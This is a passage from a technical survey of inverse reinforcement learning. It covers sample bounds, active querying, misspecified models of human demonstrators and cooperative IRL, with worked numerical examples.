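$$\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

samples, if the transition probabilities stay the same over time. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The constants leave a lot of room, however. For 10 states, 5 actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and 97% confidence, the lower bound is about 5,300 samples and the upper bound about 740 million.

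These samples are of the environment, since both bounds assume that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy. Metelli and colleagues separately calculated how many observations the learner needs to learn the policy. An optimal demonstrator takes only optimal actions, so the learner just has to find out which actions the demonstrator ever takes. If the demonstrator takes each of these at least 10% of the time, about 80 observations are necessary in the hardest version of the same example, and about 1,800 are enough. A smaller $\epsilon$ doesn't raise these numbers. A partial list of the actions is of little use, because missing one can put the estimated set at a distance of 1 from the true one.

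Other work gives the learner less freedom. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) considers a learner that must start from a fixed state and move through the environment to reach any state it wants to query. In offline IRL, the learner only has a fixed dataset. The table omits logarithmic factors and assumes a maximum reward of 1. The exponents are not directly comparable because the papers measure error differently.

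| Result | What the learner can do | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) | Query the environment and demonstrator in any state | $\gamma^2SA/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
| Metelli and colleagues | The same | $H^2SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Lindner and colleagues | Explore from a starting state and see what the demonstrator would do in the states it reaches | $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ |
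| *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* | Read a fixed dataset | $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ |

Lindner and colleagues' bound is the same as the one they derive for a learner that can query any state, but the number of samples needed in practice can differ. In a simulated environment with four long paths, their algorithm needed 10,780 samples to reach a fixed level of performance, random exploration needed 17,840, and uniform sampling with free choice of state needed 1,900. On a small grid, all the exploration strategies needed between 45 and 48.

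In the last row, $C^*$ measures how thinly the dataset covers the behaviour that matters. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), by Lazzati and colleagues, considers datasets that may not cover some actions. Suppose every recorded traveller went through the town and the learner doesn't know where the direct road leads. More records of the same kind won't show where it goes. The learner can still estimate two other sets of rewards. A reward belongs to the smaller set if it makes the town route best wherever the direct road might lead, and to the larger set if it makes the town route best for at least one place the road could lead. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), these are the tightest inner and outer limits a learner can find from such data.

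Assumptions that narrow the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations can make that set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which rewards depend only on the state. The demonstrator picks an action that leads to state X slightly more than half the time and otherwise to Y, while the alternative leads to each equally often. This choice implies that X is at least as good as Y. If the learner estimates the probability of reaching X as slightly below one half, it concludes that Y is at least as good as X, and its set of rewards is at a distance of at least 1 from the true set. If rewards may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the chosen action offsets the error. The state-only assumption can make a reward identifiable with unlimited data, but it is risky when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities.

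### Estimating one reward

For a maximum entropy demonstrator whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The learner reads a fixed set of demonstrations and can plan in the environment. When actions have certain outcomes, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

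$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\mathcal H\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d}{\beta n}$$

where $\theta$ holds the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the estimates. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so no method can do much better. The result requires $n$ to exceed a threshold, and every weight must have some effect on behaviour, which rules out features that amount to potential shaping.

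The matrix $\mathcal H$ measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour responds to each weight, so the bound discounts errors in weights that hardly affect behaviour. In the choice between A and B, $\mathcal H$ is $\beta$ times the probability of A times the probability of B, or 0.033 when $\beta=5$. After 100 choices, the typical error in the preference is about 0.25, even though the weighted squared error is only around 0.002.

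The weighting suits a learner that will act in the same environment, where small errors in the weights have even smaller effects. The model's paths fit the demonstrator's best at the true weights, and the curve is flat near that maximum, so halving the error in the weights reduces the loss of fit to a quarter. This loss therefore also shrinks as $1/n$, and halving it takes twice as many demonstrations. Under earlier guarantees, which shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$, it would take four times as many.

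Copying the demonstrator's actions can achieve the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that learning a policy with $d$ parameters of a suitable kind also takes a number of demonstrations proportional to $d$. IRL saves data only if the reward is simpler than the policy, as it was in Abbeel and Ng's grid. Without features, the number of states matters again. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, for a class of problems with two actions and $n$ states, a learner needs on the order of $n\log n$ demonstrations to identify a state-only reward from a finite list.

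Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a convention instead of features to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. They take the reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. Their learner estimates the policy from one long record of behaviour and then calculates this reward.

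The convention makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. For the traveller with $\beta=1$, the true values of $r_1$, $r_2$ and $d$ are 0, 2 and 1, but weighting each road by how often the traveller takes it gives roughly $r_1=0.20$, $r_2=0.18$ and $d=-0.44$. More data would bring the estimate closer to these incorrect values.

The rate at which this happens depends on the number of dimensions $D$ of the state and on how smoothly the demonstrator's action values vary with it. If $\alpha$ measures the smoothness and $N$ is the number of recorded steps, the squared error shrinks as

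$$\left(\frac{A\,\tau}{\beta^2N}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+D)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The mixing time $\tau$ is roughly how many steps pass before the demonstrator's situation no longer depends on where it started. Successive steps resemble each other, so 1,200 steps with a mixing time of 20 are worth only about 60 independent observations. With $\alpha=2$, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, for environments where every state can follow every other.

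### Choosing demonstrations that teach

All these numbers are for demonstrations chosen without regard to what the learner still needs to know. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) considers a teacher who knows the reward and picks the demonstrations. Its algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that rules out the most remaining candidate rewards. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) turns the problem into set cover. Each demonstration supplies some of the inequalities that define the feasible reward set, and the goal is to supply all of them with as few demonstrations as possible.

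For example, suppose a delivery robot never makes mistakes and prefers road to grass, grass to gravel, and gravel to mud. These three inequalities are enough to describe its ranking. The teacher can start the robot in any of five places, and from each it meets one or two forks. The branches of each fork rejoin, so one choice doesn't affect the next.

| Start | Forks | Inequalities shown |
|---|---|---|
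| 1 | Road or mud | None of the three |
| 2 | Road or grass, then grass or gravel | Road beats grass, grass beats gravel |
| 3 | Grass or gravel, then gravel or mud | Grass beats gravel, gravel beats mud |
| 4 | Gravel or mud | Gravel beats mud |
| 5 | Road or grass | Road beats grass |

A greedy teacher repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most missing inequalities. It might begin with start 2, which leaves only "gravel beats mud" uncovered, and then add start 3 or 4, so two demonstrations teach the whole ranking. If the starting places were random, the learner would need about four demonstrations on average, and eight to have a 95% chance of seeing all three inequalities. Start 1 is the least useful even though it shows the largest difference in reward, because "road beats mud" follows from the other three.

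Finding the smallest selection is computationally hard in general, but the greedy choice needs at most about $1+\log q$ times the minimum, where $q$ is the number of inequalities. The teacher must already know the reward, so Brown and Niekum used the method partly as a benchmark. A learner that has to choose its own questions can't need fewer demonstrations than the best-informed teacher would give it.

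### Letting the learner ask

A learner that doesn't know the reward can still choose its questions. Suppose the traveller never errs, and the learner knows only that the town route is better than the direct road by between 0 and 1.6 units. It can add a toll to the town route and see whether the traveller still takes it. With ten evenly spaced tolls, the learner can locate the advantage to within 0.15. If it instead sets each toll at the middle of the remaining range, it can locate the advantage to within 0.002 after ten answers.

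Early methods kept the environment fixed. According to Lindner and colleagues, Lopes and colleagues (2009) chose queries using a probability distribution over rewards, and Brown and colleagues (2018) chose them by how badly the learner might perform if its reward estimate were wrong. Neither method had a guarantee on the number of queries needed, and no query in a fixed environment can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

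Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which the demonstrator acts. The learner knows how each available environment works and scores environment $P$ by

$$g(P)=\big\lVert \mathcal H_{\text{past}}^{-1/2}\,\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H_{\text{past}}^{-1/2}\big\rVert$$

where $\mathcal H_P$ is the information that one round of demonstrations in $P$ gives about the reward weights, and $\mathcal H_{\text{past}}$ is the total so far. If nine rounds have informed the learner about one weight and one round about another, an environment that reveals the first scores 1/9 and one that reveals the second scores 1. The learner picks the highest score.

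After a warm-up in which the learner tries every environment in turn, the worst loss across the available environments provably shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up.

In simulations with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose its mazes performed as well with 20 demonstrations as one that tried each maze in turn did with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally rewarding.

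The advantage of active choice depended on how the environments differed. When ten random environments differed unevenly, the worst loss in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations was 0.126 with active choice and 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn. When they differed evenly, the losses were 0.029 and 0.032. These figures come from a version without the warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the mazes, the version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The simulated demonstrators followed the learner's behavioural model exactly, with a known $\beta$.

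### Planning over a shorter horizon

A learner that cannot get more demonstrations can reduce the number of explanations it considers. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner with little data often does better if it assumes a shorter planning horizon than the demonstrator's.

Their explanation is overfitting. Suppose the reward depends only on the state reached. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator looks one step ahead, only the neighbouring states can explain a choice. With a longer horizon, distant states can explain it too, and more policies become optimal for some reward. When demonstrations are few, many of these policies fit them by chance. But if the horizon is too short, the learner can't represent a demonstrator who accepts a loss now for a gain much later. The best horizon therefore grows with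 the amount of data. Xu and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. The learner infers a reward from some of the demonstrations at each of several horizons, then keeps the horizon that best predicts the others.

The shorter horizon can help the learner predict behaviour but lead it to infer the wrong reward. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.5 for the patient traveller, it concludes from the 69% who go through the town that $r_1+0.5r_2-d=0.8$. The left-hand side is 0 for the true rewards, so the learner has ruled them out.

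## What follows when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

A learner's model of the demonstrator is misspecified when it doesn't match how the demonstrator acts, for example when it assumes too short a planning horizon. People depart from any simple model out of habit, ignorance or impatience, and sometimes deliberately, to teach. The practical importance of a given error in the model depends on how much error it causes in the inferred reward.

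### Inferring the model along with the reward

The behavioural model can't be inferred from the demonstrations along with the reward unless something is assumed about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They treat a behavioural model as a function $p$ that turns any reward into a policy, so a pair $(p,R)$ explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For any $\pi$ and $R$, some $p$ satisfies this, because $p$ can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Without an assumption about $p$, the demonstrations therefore exclude no reward.

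Three explanations fit anyone who always does the same thing in the same state:

| Behavioural model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

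The greedy person is also fully rational, because they already earn the maximum reward at every step and planning couldn't earn them more. Observing the person in a second environment, which can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, doesn't help here because all three explanations extend to any environment. A machine that acts on the person's behalf under this uncertainty also risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result of Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss possible.

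A preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject any of the three explanations in the table, although it often makes learning possible despite results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying $p$ to $R$ produces the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each explanation in the table needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

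A believable account of a person is probably longer, because it must include the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers apparently influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length without proving it, but they do prove that simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward. If we reverse the true reward and assume that the person pursues the opposite of what they want, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs.

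People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and they hope that a few weak ones will be enough for a learner. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-greedy explanation, but not the greedy one, in which the person never makes a mistake. Ruling that out also requires an assumption about the reward, for instance that it depends on where actions lead and not on the actions themselves.

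Even then, general assumptions may not settle a particular case. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is rational under both. Observing her choices when she knows his cards would help to tell the two rewards apart, but only if the observer assumes something about how rational she is.

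### Modelling particular mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make stronger assumptions by specifying which mistakes a person might make. They then infer the person's preferences together with the strength of each mistake. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A learner that treats mistakes as random could predict this behaviour well and still infer that the person wants to smoke.

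One mistake they model is time inconsistency. The person multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$ instead of $\gamma^t$. With $k=1$ and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, the person switches and takes the $100. A naive person doesn't foresee such switches, while a sophisticated one does and plans around them.

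Their main example is a person choosing where to eat. The numbers here are illustrative. Doughnuts are worth 8 on arrival and −4 one step later, for a total of 4. A vegetarian café is worth nothing on arrival and 13 one step later. One doughnut shop is three steps from the start, and another is four steps away on the direct route to the café, which is six steps away. With $k=1$, the options have these values:

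| Position | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| One step from the shop on the way | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

A naive person sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. A learner that looks only at the meal infers a preference for doughnuts, although the café is worth more than three times as much in total. But someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop. A Boltzmann learner has to treat the choice of the farther shop as a random error. The learner that Evans and colleagues built can instead infer that the person is naive and that the café is better than the doughnuts, but not so much better that the person could resist them. A sophisticated person would take a longer route that avoids the shop, because even with an eight-step detour the café is worth 1.3 at the start, more than either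 doughnut shop.

A demonstrator's false beliefs can mislead a learner in a similar way. Suppose the person takes the longer route to the café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. A learner that assumes everyone knows the opening hours rules out the second explanation, so it may wrongly infer that the café was the person's first choice.

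Evans and colleagues compared their learner with human judges. In one test, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, and 54% of the judges thought the person did. A version of the learner that assumed time-consistent preferences inferred a preference for doughnuts. The judges' figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split. The test also had no true preference to compare with, so it could measure only whether the learner's inferences matched people's.

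*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare a learner that knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=10$. In random decision problems and a driving environment, assuming the wrong model increased the error far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. In one grid, a demonstrator that looked at most four steps ahead walked to a small nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away. A Boltzmann learner could explain this only by inferring that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one.

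### Which errors preserve the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. Let $f$ be the behavioural model the learner assumes, $g$ the true one and $R^*$ the true reward. With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that $g$ never produces behaviour that is impossible under $f$. Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, under a looser standard, if they have the same optimal policies.

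| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | Some, but with no simple description |

These results follow from the lemma that a model is robust to an error exactly when the real demonstrator acts as the assumed demonstrator would with an equivalent reward. A wrong $\beta$ meets this condition because it only rescales the reward.

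Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann model works for many kinds of demonstrator. One who prefers A can pick it 51% or 99% of the time, with any pattern of errors across states, and the learner will still find the optimal policy. But the naive café-goer, one step from the doughnut shop, usually takes the worse option, and the learner will treat it as the better one.

No model in the table tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct values to give nearly correct policies, but their method couldn't measure how close a result was to correct. They replaced equivalence with a distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They remove from each reward the parts that never affect how policies rank, scale the rest to length 1, and take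 half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

By this measure, their expectation was wrong. They prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5 unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

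As with transfer to a new discount factor, the worst cases involve extreme rewards. Suppose the traveller judges journeys by a discount factor of 0.9 but acts on 0.89, and the learner assumes 0.9. If the rewards are $r_1=-88.5$, $r_2=100$ and $d=1$, going through the town is better by 0.5 at 0.9 but worse by 0.5 at 0.89, so the learner infers the opposite preference. With the original rewards of 0, 2 and 1, the learner infers an advantage of 0.78 for the town instead of 0.8. But if the traveller acts on 0.5 with those same rewards, the learner infers no preference.

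Skalse and Abate also prove that when the behavioural model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models are, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. At $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann demonstrator who prefers A by 0.01 units picks it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by the same amount picks A 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour differs by half a percentage point, but the distance between their rewards is 1. Inferring the wrong preference would lose the demonstrator only 0.01 units. The distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward to the same length.

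Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these guarantees fail if even one pair of rewards violates them. They suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to exclude extreme cases, but the set must still contain the true reward. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee but don't show how large the error usually is.

### Whether a better model gives a better reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the behavioural model improves. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse.

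Hong and colleagues first prove that, for any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small divergence, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The true $\theta$ is near 0, so low numbers are better, but the demonstrator greatly overrates an interval around 1 that is narrow enough to keep the divergence small. If the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers a $\theta$ near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the demonstrator's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

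Their second theorem gives a condition under which the error is bounded. Write $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed model, $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's true behaviour, $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the learner's estimate. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of every action's probability to curve downwards in $\theta$ by at least some amount $c$. Then

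$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;E_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

With unlimited data, the learner picks the $\tilde\theta$ that fits the behaviour best. The fit at $\theta^*$ falls short of perfect prediction by exactly the divergence, so $\tilde\theta$ can fit better by at most that amount. Because of the curvature, $\tilde\theta$ must fit better by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between it and $\theta^*$. So if the divergence is small, the distance must be too.

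The bound can be loose. In the choice between A and B with $\beta=1$ and preferences of up to 5 units either way, $c$ is 0.0066 and the factor $2/c$ is about 300. If the model predicts A 62% of the time and the demonstrator picks it 69% of the time, the bound allows an error of up to 1.8 units, but the actual error is 0.3.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor:

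$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\frac{2AR_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and true discount factors. The divergence disappears as the two factors converge. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and factors of 0.90 and 0.89, however, the formula gives 9.1. A model that guesses uniformly among five actions never has a divergence above 1.6, so the bound says nothing useful about an error of this size.

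This result rests on different assumptions from Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, which it seems to contradict. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity caused by shaping. They also measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance is small between two tiny rewards with opposite signs and large between a reward and a scaled-up copy of itself. They add that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give an example where it fails, a nine-square grid in which moving up is optimal when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

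Their experiments fit the optimistic theorem. In three simulated grids, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from demonstrators who could instead settle for a closer square worth 1. Some demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others were too impatient. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these cases, the error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence was small.

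For the human test, Hong and colleagues collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate the pooled data. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model was a mixture of near-optimal flying and the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred location fell steadily as the share of the imitation policy rose. Raising that share moved the model directly towards the correct one. A researcher who doesn't know the correct model can't do this, and could improve the predictions in some states while making them worse in others.

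All these experiments inferred a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguities behind the negative theorems. The results support the view that small errors in the model are tolerable when the learner already knows most of the reward. A better model may also be hard to find. Hong and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

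Demonstrators who are still learning pose a separate problem because their behaviour changes over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model such a demonstrator in two ways. In the first, it has no regret, meaning that its average excess loss over the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero over time. In the second, it gradually approaches a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the demonstrator's reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

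### Declaring how good each demonstrator is

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid assuming how mistakes arise. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares a number $\epsilon_k$, the most that this demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of steps in which demonstrator $k$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. A reward $r$ is feasible if

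$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d\;-\;r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

where the maximum covers everything a policy could achieve. To give $\epsilon_k$ a fixed scale, the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. All the conditions can be written as linear inequalities, so standard software can search the set.

For example, suppose one demonstrator picks A 80% of the time and has a declared $\epsilon$ of 0.1. If A is better by $x$, this demonstrator loses $0.2x$ on average, so $x$ can be at most 0.5. If B is better by $x$, the loss is $0.8x$, so $x$ can be at most 0.125. A second demonstrator, who picks A 95% of the time with an $\epsilon$ of 0.02, lowers these limits to 0.4 and 0.02.

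Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's $\epsilon$ is less than $\alpha/z$, where $z$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time the new one spends outside those pairs. A reward that gives $1/z$ to each visited pair and nothing to the rest makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. Under that reward the new demonstrator loses $\alpha/z$, which exceeds its $\epsilon$, so the reward is no longer feasible.

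Two further theorems bound how far from optimal the truly best behaviour could be under any remaining reward. Both assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. In the first, the gap is small if some demonstrator, or some mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost optimally and has a small $\epsilon$. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but some demonstrator must rule out each reward that is wrong by more than $\delta$. This demonstrator's loss must be within $\delta$ of its declared limit under some correct reward, and moving from that reward to the wrong one must favour the optimal behaviour over the demonstrator's, so that the loss exceeds the limit. The proof therefore depends on nearly exact limits and on demonstrators who cover enough of the environment.

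Kim and colleagues compare this approach with maximum entropy IRL and with methods that infer a reward from a ranking of demonstrators. For each alternative, they construct datasets on which the first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small gap while the alternative's error stays above a fixed constant. Maximum entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including mistakes they share. These datasets prove that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

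The experiments tested demonstrators with partial knowledge. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, each demonstrator acted optimally except that it ignored the portals it didn't know. The table gives the average loss of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
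| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL gained almost nothing from twenty demonstrators who each knew a different portal, because at any portal nearly all of them made the same mistake. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it used extra information, choosing among the feasible rewards by maximising the demonstrators' advantage over a policy assumed to be worse. Both methods treated all demonstrators as equally reliable, with $\epsilon=0.1$ or $\beta=1$, even when some knew many more portals than others.

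A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five kinds of tool call. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The new method's scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from giving every answer the same score.

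The weak point is that someone has to set each $\epsilon_k$ in advance. Each is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, because it limits how irrational we assume a person can be, and we can't infer it from their behaviour. When the values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance and constraint violations.

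That procedure can miss a serious error. Suppose the demonstrator who picks A 80% of the time does so out of habit but prefers B by 0.6. The true loss is then 0.48. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 excludes the true reward, but many other rewards still satisfy the constraint, so the user sees no violation. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.5 brings the true reward back into the set, along with every possible preference for A.

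## Incentives of a demonstrator who knows it is observed

A strategic demonstrator may accept a lower reward now to influence what the learner infers. Whether this helps or harms the learner depends on what the demonstrator wants it to do afterwards.

### Shared interests

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a demonstrator who wants the learner to succeed. In the cooperative IRL game, a human demonstrates and a robot learns. The game is a two-player Markov decision process, so the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a^H,a^R)$ and the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depend on both the human's action $a^H$ and the robot's action $a^R$. Only the human knows the reward parameters $\theta$, but both players know a prior over the starting state and $\theta$.

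The human and the robot both see the state and each other's actions, and they receive the same reward. The robot tries to earn reward for the human, so if she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than get coffee for itself. The rules don't mention teaching, but the human benefits from teaching the robot because a better-informed robot earns more of the reward they share.

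Finding the best pair of policies is easier in this game than in the general problem of two agents with different information, which can take doubly exponential time to solve. Because $\theta$ is the only private information here, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action listed for her own $\theta$. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The number of states is only the number of original states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. The reduction also shows that the robot doesn't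 need to remember the whole history, because some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$.

This solution is what the human and robot could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned $\theta$. A person and a robot that had never met might coordinate less well.

### Why an expert demonstration may teach badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert demonstrations. In their example, the human gives one demonstration, then the robot acts once alone. Both make paperclips and staples, and $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p+(1-\theta)q$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human can make $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$, with paperclips listed first. The robot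 can make $(0,90)$, $(50,50)$ or $(90,0)$.

A literal human maximises her own immediate reward. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. Its best option is to act on the average, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta=0.5$ and makes 50 of each, because these are worth 50 in total, while 90 of either would be worth 45.

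Now suppose the true $\theta$ is 0.49:

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 1.02 | (0,90) | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | 1.00 | (50,50) | 50 | 51 |
| (2,0) | 0.98 | (90,0) | 44.1 | 45.08 |

Making one of each costs the human 0.02 immediately and gains her 4.1 later. In general, two staples lead to a total of $2(1-\theta)+90(1-\theta)=92(1-\theta)$, and one of each leads to 51. The two are equal when

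$$92(1-\theta)=51,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{41}{92}\approx0.446$$

By symmetry, making two paperclips becomes better than making one of each when $\theta$ exceeds $51/92\approx0.554$. A human who wants to teach therefore makes one of each when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$.

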